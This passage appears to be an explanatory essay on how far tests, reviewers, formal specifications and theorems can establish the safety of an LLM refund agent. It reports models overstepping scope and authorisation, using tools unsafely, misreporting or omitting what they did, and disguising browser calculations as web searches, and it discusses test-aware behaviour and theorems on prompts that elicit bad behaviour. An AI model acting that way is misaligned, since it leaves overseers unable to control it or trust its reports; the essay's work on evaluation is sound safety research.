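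The running total would have stopped the two refunds of 120 dollars, and the limit on each approval deals with the postage. But the new rule contains decisions that the shop may not have made deliberately. It leaves out replacement machines and lets the customer with two orders collect 300 dollars.

It would help if language models could write such specifications. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and concluded that translating natural language into formal specifications is the main bottleneck in verifying agents. The review's main figure comes from *Planetarium* (2024), a benchmark on which only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations were correct in meaning. It tests whether models can turn a description of a planning problem into a formal language called PDDL. A PDDL problem lists the objects, their starting state and the goal, and other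 software then searches for a plan. GPT-4o's output appeared valid in 94.4 per cent of cases, but it described the problem the model had received in only 24.8 per cent. The 34.2 per cent belongs to the best model that researchers had trained further for the task.

The range covers two results from 2024 on three simple planning domains, one of them about stacking blocks. Current models may do far better. The gap between 94.4 and 24.8 per cent is the more lasting lesson, because software that detects badly formed specifications can't tell when a well-formed one has the wrong meaning.

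A small example shows what can follow. Engineers often write rules about the order of events in temporal logic, where G means "at every moment" and F means "now or at some later moment". A model asked to formalise "no large refund without approval" might write:

G(pay → F approve)

This is a perfectly good formula. It requires an approval to follow every large payment sooner or later, so an agent that pays on Monday and gets the manager's signature on Friday satisfies it. The shop wanted a different one:

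(¬pay) W approve

It forbids any large payment before an approval (W means "weak until", which also permits the case where neither ever happens). A sound checker given the first formula would correctly report that the agent meets it. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance.

Newer results leave the size of the problem uncertain. A survey by Dantas and colleagues reports that leading models write well-formed temporal logic more than 90 per cent of the time, but that no study has shown a rate of errors in meaning below 10 per cent for open-ended tasks. The survey gives seven of its nine principal claims its lowest certainty rating, so its figures deserve some caution. In a 2025 study, GPT-5 scored 96.3 per cent on a combined measure of accuracy when judging whether plans conformed to a specification, but nobody established whether the formal models it built were faithful to the plans.

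The shop's simple answer to all this is to write the specification itself. The improved refund rule is one sentence long, and a manager could read it and object to the part about two orders. Some tools help by asking the user about any ambiguous requirement, which reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. This answer seems good enough for a narrow rule about money.

The answer weakens as rules grow broader, since a shop that wants its agent to be "fair to customers" has no table to consult. A formal rule also covers only the cases its writer thought of, whereas a core model with the plain English sentence in its prompt may well treat a 240-dollar voucher as equivalent to a refund. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were relying on this kind of common sense. The shop can use code for the cases it foresaw and the sentence for the rest, but a proof will cover only the code.

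### Reliable parts can make an unreliable whole

Suppose the core model's drafts break the rule 1 per cent of the time and the reviewer misses 5 per cent of bad drafts. The rate of undetected failures is then 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000 drafts.

That holds only if the two calls make errors independently. As with the telephone story, whatever misleads the core model may also mislead the reviewer. The shop would not detect this by measuring the miss rate on bad drafts its staff invented. In the worst case, the reviewer misses every lapse, and the rate is 1 in 100.

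Real cases probably lie between these extremes. Let *s* be the share of the core model's lapses that come from a blind spot it shares with the reviewer, and suppose the reviewer always misses those and misses 5 per cent of the rest. With *n* reviewers, any of which can veto a draft, and which err independently outside the blind spot, the rate of undetected failures is

0.01 × (s + (1 − s) × 0.05^n)

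| Share of lapses in the blind spot | One reviewer | Ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10^15 |
| 10% | 1 in 690 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 190 | 1 in 200 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

A blind spot that accounts for a tenth of the lapses nearly triples the failure rate with one reviewer. With ten reviewers, it raises the risk from negligible to one failure in a thousand, and adding more copies of the same reviewer would not help. This is a serious problem for the proposal to let an agent act only when ten instances of a model agree.

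*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) provides some evidence on what a reviewer of this kind achieves in practice. The 1 October 2026 version compares six models from different companies, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model answered the same test questions directly and inside three scaffolds. One scaffold, ReAct, lets the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools. In another, the same model criticises its first answer under a different prompt and can then revise it once. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into smaller ones, answers them separately and combines the answers. The questions tested for social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe) and whether the model refuses the right requests.

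Across 60,112 scored responses, the models gave a safe answer 75.9 per cent of the time without a scaffold and 75.0 per cent with the critic. That overall difference is too small to matter much, but the differences on particular kinds of question were larger. The critic raised scores on misconceptions by about 4 points and on sycophancy by about 2. On bias questions whose answer was in the accompanying passage, accuracy fell from 84.9 to 67.9 per cent. A follow-up experiment suggests that the prompts' insistence on checking for bias caused this drop. Gringras kept the number of model calls fixed and varied only that insistence. The most insistent version lowered accuracy on the bias questions in all six models, by 2 points for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mistral Large 2, and the models more often answered that the passage did not give the answer. A refund reviewer under strict orders to look for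 fraud might turn away honest customers in the same way.

Gringras's result shows that adding a reviewer does not necessarily make a system safer on average. It does not directly measure shared blind spots, because Gringras did not record how often the critic missed an error that the same model had made.

The map-reduce scaffold did worst, with 68.6 per cent safe answers. Most of the tests were multiple-choice, and the step that split up the questions usually dropped the answer options, so the model had to answer without them. When Gringras put the options back, four of five models recovered between 40 and 91 per cent of what they had lost, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. Much of the damage came from information lost between steps, so someone who examined the splitting, answering and combining steps separately might have found nothing wrong.

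The form of a question affected scores substantially even without such a loss. In a separate experiment with five models, Gringras posed matched questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 33.7 per cent in the multiple-choice form to 53.3 per cent in the open-ended form, and the bias and misconception scores rose by about 5 and 6 points. On a test of general knowledge, the open-ended form lowered scores by 9 points. Software scored the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so part of each gap may come from the scoring. A multiple-choice test of refund policy is therefore a poor guide to how the shop's agent will write to customers.

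Averages over models can be just as misleading. Under map-reduce, overall resistance to sycophancy rose by only 0.4 points, but Opus 4.6 fell from 49.0 to 32.2 per cent, while Llama 4 rose from 11.0 to 29.8 per cent on the same questions. Gringras concludes that developers must test each configuration separately. He acknowledges as a weakness that Opus 4.6 helped to build the software that tested it. Leaving that model out reduced the overall map-reduce effect from 7.3 to 5.6 points.

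A smaller experiment found a similar dependence on the model. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, gave medical, legal and technical questions to three models under four scaffolds, which here were just different system prompts. One prompt was plain, and the other three told the model to ask clarifying questions, to propose a plan first, or to help the user verify the answer. Two raters, who did not know which prompt had produced each of the 180 transcripts, scored from 0 to 2 how well the answer helped a user to check it.

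On questions that left out important details, the verification prompt raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score from 0.42 to the maximum of 2. GPT-4o scored 0.33 under all four prompts. Llama 4 Scout scored 1.25 with the plain prompt and 0.50 with the verification prompt. Each average rests on 12 transcripts, and helping a user check an answer is different from obeying a prohibition. Still, the effect on Claude was large, and a developer who assumed from it that the prompt would also help the other two models would have been wrong.

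Vishwarupe and colleagues also make a general argument, in which deployed behaviour is B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S the scaffold and C the setting in which people use it. Two clinics could use identical weights, with one passing questions straight to the model and the other requiring it to ask about medication and allergies first. Tests of the model alone could not distinguish the two deployments. This correctly shows that evidence about M is insufficient by itself, but someone who also had exact facts about S and C might still be able to prove something about B.

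Some claims about a whole system follow from claims about its parts. If a layer can only block actions, adding it cannot increase the number of forbidden ones. The shop can therefore claim that at most 1 per cent of drafts lead to a forbidden refund, however closely the reviewer's errors match the core model's. The code check gives a much stronger result on the same principle.

The principle fails when a layer can change what the others do. Gringras's critic could prompt a revision that was worse than the original answer. The refund agent's scaffold also returns rejected drafts to the core model. If it allows five revisions, a conversation can contain six drafts. If each draft has at most a 1 per cent chance of breaking the rule, the chance that any draft in the conversation breaks it is at most 6 per cent.

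### What undecidability rules out

The theory of computation sets a limit on what any automatic checker can do. Whether that limit applies to an AI system depends on how much memory the system has.

A core model by itself accepts an input of limited length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an input of 20 tokens, or about fifteen English words, can take 100,000^20 = 10^100 forms. A computer that had tried a billion inputs per second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10^26 of them. But the number of possible inputs is finite, so if replies also have a maximum length, a long enough search would determine whether any input gives the model more than a one-in-a-million chance of proposing a forbidden refund.

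A huge number of inputs does not prevent a proof, either. The payment function can also receive a huge number of different amounts and approval tables, but a few lines of reasoning cover them all because the function only makes some comparisons. Nobody knows a comparably short argument about a large network's weights. Even with such an argument, one could usually prove only that a forbidden proposal is very unlikely, because the softmax gives every token a nonzero probability.

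A scaffold can remove the limit on memory. In 1936, Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a finite table of rules, and can carry out any computation a modern computer can. If a core model could reliably look up entries in such a table, a scaffold could store the tape in files and call the model to look up the rule for each step. With unlimited storage, this agent could run any program.

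Turing also proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. For any program Q, we can build a refund agent that runs Q and then, if Q stops, pays out 240 dollars without approval. This agent breaks the rule exactly when Q stops. A checker that could correctly decide whether any given agent breaks the rule could therefore also decide whether any given program stops, so no such checker can exist. Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, extends the result to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or all lack.

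The theorem applies to a single method that must give a correct answer for every system. It does not prevent a proof that a particular agent is safe. If the shop's code check sits in front of the payment tool, no choice of Q can cause an unapproved payment of 240 dollars. This can be proved without determining whether Q stops.

Undecidability does not prevent useful automatic checkers, as long as they may sometimes answer "unknown". Many programming languages come with a checker that rejects some harmless programs because it cannot prove they are free of certain errors, and programmers learn to write code that it accepts. A developer can also give an agent a fixed amount of memory and a limit of, say, 50 model calls per conversation. Questions about the agent then become decidable in principle, though checking every case would still be infeasible.

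## What a record of passed tests shows

Most of what a shop knows about its core model comes from trying it out. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. "The agent never proposes a forbidden refund" is a claim about every possible conversation, so a single forbidden refund refutes it, but 10,000 conversations without one don't prove it, because all the others remain untried. Dijkstra calculated that testing a 27-bit integer multiplier on every pair of numbers would take more than 10,000 years. With a language model, even trying every input once would not be enough, because the same input can produce different replies.

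### A model that failed its tests

In late September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex the following month. Saachi Jain, who heads the company's work on safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model had gone ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and had sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had and had not done.

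Tests are good at finding reasons to hold a model back. OpenAI had a sound reason once its model overstepped in testing, even without explaining why it did so or proving anything about its weights. OpenAI also did not need to know how often the model would have overstepped with real customers, which is harder to determine.

The "bar" was not a claim about every case, though. OpenAI compared the model with its predecessor and found it worse on two safety evaluations. Seven weeks later the company released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report on that model. According to the report, it did as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. A developer that releases a model has therefore judged the model's failures acceptable, and some of those failures are on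 record.

### The rule of three

Suppose the core model has an unknown probability *p* of proposing a forbidden refund in any one conversation. The shop runs *n* independent test conversations and sees no failure. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. With 95 per cent confidence, the shop can rule out every value of *p* that would have made a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value it cannot rule out satisfies

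(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A large retailer's agent might handle a million conversations a day, and the last column of the table shows how many failures each bound would allow at that volume.

| Clean test conversations | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day in a million conversations |
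|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. But a model that fails regularly can also pass every test. A model that broke the rule once in 10,000 conversations would have a 37 per cent chance of passing all 10,000 tests, and would make about 100 forbidden proposals a day once deployed.

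A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so one failure in 10,000 conversations still supports a bound of roughly 0.05 per cent. Developers are often tempted to amend the prompt after such a failure and rerun the same tests until they all pass. The rule of three no longer applies to the final record, because the developer chose the prompt for its success on those tests.

The bound also applies to the average failure rate over all conversations. If a customer claimed that a manager had agreed by telephone in only 20 of the 10,000 tests, passing all 20 would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent in such conversations.

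If every step of a task has an independent probability *q* of breaking a rule, the probability of at least one breach in 100 steps is

1 − (1 − q)^100

If each step fails independently with probability *q*, the chance of at least one failure in a 100-step task is about 3 per cent when *q* is 0.03 per cent, 10 per cent when *q* is 0.1 per cent, and 63 per cent when *q* is 1 per cent. To keep the risk for the whole task below one in a million, each step would have to fail less than about once in 100 million times. Showing this would take about 300 million steps without a failure. Testing complete tasks would require the same number of steps, because 3 million tasks of 100 steps each contain 300 million steps.

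The steps of a real task are unlikely to be independent. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) cites research in which language models made more mistakes when their earlier responses contained errors. A failure rate measured on the early steps of a task may therefore underestimate the rate on later ones.

### Four assumptions

The rule of three holds when the trials are independent and drawn from one population, the grader is reliable, and the system stays the same. Language model tests can break each of these conditions, and the result usually looks just as impressive when they do.

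Test writers often produce thousands of conversations from a few templates by changing the names, products and amounts. If the model handles each template either always well or always badly, then 10,000 conversations from 50 templates amount to only 50 independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.03 per cent to about 6 per cent. Running one conversation 10,000 times is the extreme case, since it measures only the randomness of the sampling for that conversation.

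The tests must also resemble the conversations that customers will have. Suppose 1 per cent of real conversations contain a trick that no test included. The tests put no limit on how often the model fails on it, so the bound for all conversations becomes about 1.03 per cent, or at most 10,300 failures a day instead of the 300 the shop expected. The bound will rise further if more customers use the trick.

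OpenAI has tried to reduce this mismatch by testing on real traffic. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes the method, called Deployment Simulation. The researchers take users' anonymised conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off at a certain point, and have the unreleased model write the next response. They then count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs and compare this with how often it occurs in real use after release. The trial covered four models in the GPT-5 series, about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before they could see any data from real use.

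When a misbehaviour became significantly more or less frequent between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for standard tests and 50 per cent for chance. It also revealed that GPT-5.1 had been using its browser as a calculator and presenting the results to users as web searches, a behaviour no one had thought to test for. Because it uses old traffic, the simulation cannot test for tricks that customers have yet to invent. Even if it found no failures in all 1.3 million conversations, the true failure rate could still be two in a million.

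A test can rank models correctly but give a wrong estimate of how often each one fails. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, perhaps because of how they interpreted the test's purpose. Still, models that scored better on the test tended to do better in real use. A developer could therefore rely on such a test to choose between two models, but not to establish an upper limit on failures.

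Then there is the grader, the person or program that decides whether each conversation passed. If it misses a share *m* of failures at random, the bound rises from 3/n to

3/(n(1 − m))

so a grader that misses half of them doubles it. A systematic blind spot does more damage. A program that checks each payment separately will pass every split refund, however many conversations it grades. A grader that relies on the agent's own summary of its work inherits any false statements in it. With a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which misreported its actions, the grader would have to read the log of tool calls instead.

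Finally, the system in use must be the one the shop tested. A new model version, an edited prompt or an extra tool makes it a different system, so strictly speaking the count of clean conversations goes back to zero. In practice, developers don't restart the count, because they assume that a small change has small effects. That assumption is often true, but the clean record doesn't support it.

### The limits for ultra-reliable software

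Engineers faced the same arithmetic when computers began to fly aircraft. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined it in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Suppose a flight control system may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. It must then run for an average of at least ten billion hours, or over a million years, between failures. Even with 10,000 copies tested in parallel, the first failure would be expected only after more than a century.

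Engineers can add redundancy by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If the versions fail independently, they will rarely fail together, so each needs only a modestly low failure rate. Butler and Finelli argued that this independence has to be shown. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, 27 separately written versions of one program failed together far more often than independence would predict. To show that joint failures are rare enough, engineers would have to test the combined system for as long as they would have tested a single program. Likewise, a shop with several reviewers would have to observe how often all of them miss the same bad draft.

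Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), by asking what a reasonable person should believe after a period without failures. Someone who starts with no particular view of the failure rate, and then watches a program run for *t* hours without a fault, should expect it to survive another *s* hours with probability

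t/(t + s)

When *s* equals *t*, the probability is one half, so a program with a clean record has an even chance of running cleanly for as long again. After 10,000 clean conversations, the refund agent would have an even chance of getting through the next 10,000 cleanly. At a million conversations a day, it would handle those in about 14 minutes.

People can be more confident than the tests alone justify if they have other grounds, such as a simple design or a long history with similar programs. Littlewood and Strigini argued that the extra confidence then comes from those grounds. After a thousand hours of testing, an engineer can believe that a program will average a million hours between failures only if they more or less believed it before the tests.

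The comparison with aircraft is partly unfair to the shop. A wrong refund costs 240 dollars and kills nobody, so the shop may accept a failure rate that tests can support. Language model tests also run in parallel on rented computers. At an assumed price of one cent per conversation, 3 million conversations would cost 30,000 dollars, which a large retailer could afford. It is difficult, however, to write 3 million conversations that are independent, resemble real use and can be graded reliably.

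### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A record of passes and failures does not show how likely the model was to fail on each request. Of two requests it handled correctly, one may have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong and the other one in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this chance, which they call the elicitation probability of a request, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. One way to estimate it is to sample many replies to the same request and count the bad ones. If the bad output is a particular piece of text, multiplying together the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens takes much less computation.

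The forecast is based on the riskiest requests in the sample. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues turn each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the worst flood in a century, gives reason to expect the highest scores to rise in a straight line with ln n. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of requests. Along the line, every tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor.

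Suppose the shop measures 1,000 refund requests this way, finds the first two values in the table below, and extends the line. The numbers are invented, and −log Q(n) halves with each row.

| Requests (n) | Chance of failure for the riskiest one in n | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | forecast |
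| 1 million | about 1 in 3 | forecast |

An ordinary test of these 1,000 requests would almost certainly have shown no failures. The forecast is that a million requests will probably include one on which the model fails about a third of the time.

To test their method, which is based on extreme scores, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the probability that several versions of Anthropic's Claude would give a particular harmful answer. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how risky the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been much larger. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve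 to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk, which is the worse mistake for safety, 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the method based on extremes.

Another experiment resembles the refund agent more closely because it varied the system prompt. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts that gave the model different jobs and personalities, and asked it multiple-choice questions about topics such as gaining power or avoiding being switched off. Here the forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average.

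The method extends the evidence by two or three orders of magnitude, but only if the straight line continues beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked this only up to sizes they could measure directly. They also assumed that the test queries and the later ones come from the same population, so a new refund trick would invalidate the forecast, as it would the rule of three. The result is a best estimate with no confidence level, so a shop could reasonably use it to decide which requests to investigate, but should not quote it as a bound.

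### Noticing that the model has changed

When a provider updates the core model, the shop needs to know whether its old test results still apply. Repeating every test is slow. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes a quicker check that needs no access to the weights.

The auditor gives each prompt to both the old version and the new one. A scoring function rates the two replies between 0 and 1, for example for how offensive they are. A small neural network, φ, learns from the earlier scores to tell the versions apart, and in effect places a bet on the next pair. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each prompt by

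(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

where *b* and *b′* are the two scores and ε is the amount of change that the auditor is willing to tolerate. If the versions differ by no more than ε, on a measure of distance built from the same kind of network, no way of betting can push the expected wealth above 1. A theorem from 1939 by the mathematician Jean Ville then limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 to one in twenty. The auditor can check the total after every prompt and stop the moment it gets there, and the risk of a false alarm stays at or below 5 per cent. Checking an ordinary significance test after every prompt would push the risk well above that.

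Richter and colleagues took three open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned them to remove their safety training, and saved ten altered versions of each. With at most 2,000 prompts, the test detected a change in almost 80 per cent of runs even for the versions of Llama 3 that had changed least. When they compared a model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5 per cent. In a separate translation trial, 100 prompts were enough in nearly every run to distinguish Llama 3 from a model that translated much better.

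A result from Richter and colleagues shows why such a check is useful. When they trained Llama 3 on a set of unrelated tasks that included describing computer code and detecting stereotypes, its output became more toxic than that of a Llama 3 model trained to refuse less. A developer who had fine-tuned the model to describe code would probably not have thought to repeat the toxicity tests.

The proof covers false alarms, so an alarm is strong evidence of a change. The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence that nothing changed, because the test is certain to detect a difference only in the long run, and only if the network learns well enough. If an update caused the agent to break the refund rule in 0.03 per cent of conversations, a run of 1,000 prompts would contain no breach 74 per cent of the time. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that the test is not designed for such isolated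 changes, and that nobody has a good scoring function for behaviour such as deception.

### Whether the test measures the agent's behaviour

A test can have millions of independent trials and still measure the wrong thing. In psychology, a questionnaire has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to. For instance, people who score high on an extraversion questionnaire should be more outgoing in daily life. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that many safety tests of language models lack construct validity when people use the results to judge agents.

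They criticise tests that give a core model a short description of a situation and ask what it would do. In their example, the description says that an email has announced the model will be replaced tomorrow, points out that it could secretly copy itself, and asks whether it will. An agent in that situation would instead see colleagues arranging lunch, a fire safety policy, a cheerful announcement of the new version and a folder of deployment files, and nobody would tell it that it faced a choice. A shop might also ask its core model whether a 240-dollar refund needs a manager's approval and get the right answer every time. This tests whether the model knows the rule, but the agent could still break it halfway through a long conversation with an angry customer.

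Inferring the agent's behaviour from the model's answers requires assuming that the model will act in line with those answers once it is inside a scaffold. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt this because an agent receives longer and messier inputs, can take many more actions, interacts with its surroundings over time, and reasons using stored memories and plans. They cite studies in which models refused harmful requests in a chat but carried out the same requests as agents. In another study, standard safety training corrected a misaligned model's behaviour in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

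Their comparisons of one model in both settings bear directly on the question. They also cite findings that tools and structured reasoning make models better at solving problems, but these are less relevant because they concern ability, and a more able agent might have the same inclinations as before. A test can also be valid even if answers and behaviour differ a great deal, as long as they vary together. The extraversion questionnaire works even though filling in a form is nothing like going to a party. OpenAI similarly found that better test scores went with better behaviour in real use, but its evaluations gave models tasks to perform, so the finding does little to defend questionnaires.

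Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary and the question open. They accept that a questionnaire may be a valid test of a model that people use only for chat. Their conclusion about agents still seems right, because Gringras and others have found that scaffolds shift safety scores differently for different models. Anyone who wants to judge an agent by its core model's answers should first show that those answers correlate with the agent's behaviour.

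They suggest doing so by training a model to have a known fault (a "model organism") and seeing whether the test detects it in a range of scaffolds and situations. If the test passes the faulty model as readily as a sound one, it does not measure that fault. A shop that cannot train models could do something similar by writing a prompt that makes its agent accept stories about telephone approvals, and running its usual tests on the sabotaged agent. The tests might well miss the fault if the test customers never tell such a story. If the tests caught it, that would be some evidence that they can find faults of that kind, provided the agent does not behave differently when it recognises a test.

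## Failures that passing tests cannot rule out

The refund shop can settle many doubts about its agent by running more test conversations. But more conversations of the same kind help very little if a fraudster chooses what to write, if the core model reacts to a secret trigger, or if the model behaves differently when something suggests it is being tested. Researchers have published mathematical arguments about all three situations. How much each argument should worry the shop depends on its premises, and the conclusion people quote from one argument does not follow from its proof.

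### Inputs chosen by an adversary

If the core model proposes a forbidden refund in one ordinary conversation in a billion, it will almost certainly pass 3 million tests, and at a million conversations a day the shop can expect about one failure every three years. But this estimate, like the rule of three, assumes that customers do not know which messages cause failures. A fraudster who finds one message that works can send it again every day.

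Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give conditions under which such a message must exist. They treat a model as a blend of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved, rather as its training data came from both polite and abusive writers. Every sentence has a score between −1 and +1 for the behaviour in question. The argument then runs:

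1. The model's probability distribution over text is P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊, where P₋ is the badly behaved component and its weight α is above zero.
2. Whatever prompt comes first, P₋ continues with an average score no higher than some negative number γ.
3. Text from P₋ stays distinguishable from text from P₊. On average, the log-probability of each new sentence from P₋ is higher under P₋ than under P₊ by more than β.
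4. Therefore, for any small ε, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε.

The proof relies on Bayes's rule. After a prompt *s*, the odds that the model continues from the bad component are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

If each sentence of the prompt is e^β times as probable under the bad component, *n* sentences multiply the odds by e^(βn). The theorem gives a sufficient prompt length, in sentences, of

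(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

The table applies this formula with ε = 0.01 and rounds up.

| Weight of the bad component (α) | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 13 sentences | 3 | 1 |
| 1 in a million | 20 sentences | 4 | 1 |
| 1 in a billion | 27 sentences | 6 | 2 |

Making the bad component a million times rarer only about doubles the length of the prompt.

Under some further assumptions, Wolf and colleagues prove similar results for systems with extra protection. An instruction placed before the user's text, like the shop's refund rule, lengthens the required prompt roughly in proportion to its own length. Sampling *n* replies and keeping the best one adds only ln(n)/β sentences to the prompt. With β = 5, choosing the best of a million replies would add fewer than three sentences, even with a perfect scorer. In a conversation, the user also has to supply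 more text to counteract the model's own well-behaved replies.

The first premise is easy to meet, since the softmax gives every text a probability above zero, but the second and third do not follow from it. For example, a model could make a random slip in one sentence in a billion, independently of everything written before. No prompt can make these slips more common, because no part of the model persists in bad behaviour. The theorem therefore does not cover every behaviour of non-zero probability, although a quick reading of the paper's abstract may suggest that it does.

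Wolf and colleagues tested how closely Llama 2 13B chat, an open-weight model, fits the theory. Nobody can extract the two components from a model, so they used a separately trained model in place of the bad component. For one behaviour, agreeableness, the chat model began behaving badly after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicted. A standard protective prompt delayed this by about one sentence. They also estimated that β was about five times as large in the chat model as in the original model without safety training. They conjecture that such training might therefore make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out. The experiments tested attitudes expressed in text, not tool calls such as a payment.

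### A theorem about guardrails

A more recent result seems to need no assumptions about components. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) extends Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem to guardrails, the filters and rules that decide which prompts an AI system will act on. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where Apostol Vassilev is a senior scientist, his proof implies that no AI system's rules can withstand every possible prompt.

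In a preprint with the same title, Vassilev (2025) adapts a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974:

1. A policy makes infinitely many prompts unacceptable, because anyone can lengthen an unacceptable prompt with irrelevant text.
2. The guardrails amount to a checker, a fixed program that accepts a statement only if it comes with a valid proof.
3. For any number *n*, only finitely many programs are *n* bits long or shorter. So for infinitely many unacceptable prompts *x*, it is true that every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits.
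4. If the checker accepted a proof of such a statement, a program could search through all prompts and proofs and output the first *x* it found with one. This program needs only about log₂ n bits to store *n*, plus a fixed amount for everything else.
5. For large *n*, the searching program is shorter than *n* bits, yet it outputs *x*. This contradicts the statement that the checker accepted, so the checker can never accept one.

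This argument establishes that some true statements about unacceptable prompts have no proof that the checker accepts. But these statements concern the length of computer programs, not whether a prompt is harmful or whether the system will act on it. A filter can block a message without proving anything about the shortest program that prints it. Vassilev also defines unacceptable prompts as those that the policy blocks, so the prompts in the proof never get through. His version for prompts of limited length has another gap. In one of its two cases, the statement is false for every prompt, but Vassilev counts this as confirming a theorem that requires a true statement.

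A finite set of guardrails can block every harmful prompt. If the shop's filter accepted only fifty harmless questions, word for word, no other prompt would reach the model. Such a filter would be nearly useless for customer service, so a correct theorem would have to be limited to guardrails that let people write freely. Vassilev's informal argument is more convincing for these. People can phrase the same request in endlessly many ways, and a finite set of rules for interpreting language will probably miss some.

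*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves a related limit without this gap. It applies Turing's result about whether programs stop to a gatekeeper that decides which programs may run. One example program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the program will never perform that action, but nobody has proved the conjecture. Pérez-Acle ran the program for up to a million steps and saw no violation.

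A gatekeeper that permits only programs it can prove harmless will block some harmless ones, as the automatic checkers described earlier do. Pérez-Acle shows that at least one of these blocked harmless programs is about as long as the gatekeeper's rulebook. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that hard cases rarely arise by chance, so the difficulty comes mainly from people who construct them. This limit applies to programs, not prompts, but the shop faces a similar choice when it cannot check a refund.

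### What a working prompt costs

Even if a prompt that defeats the safeguards exists, an attacker has to find it. Vassilev's proof gives no method for finding such a prompt. A six-sentence prompt of about 100 tokens can take 10^500 forms, far too many to try blindly, although a guided search can do much better. Vassilev wants defenders to search continuously for new attacks and update their guardrails until "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*.

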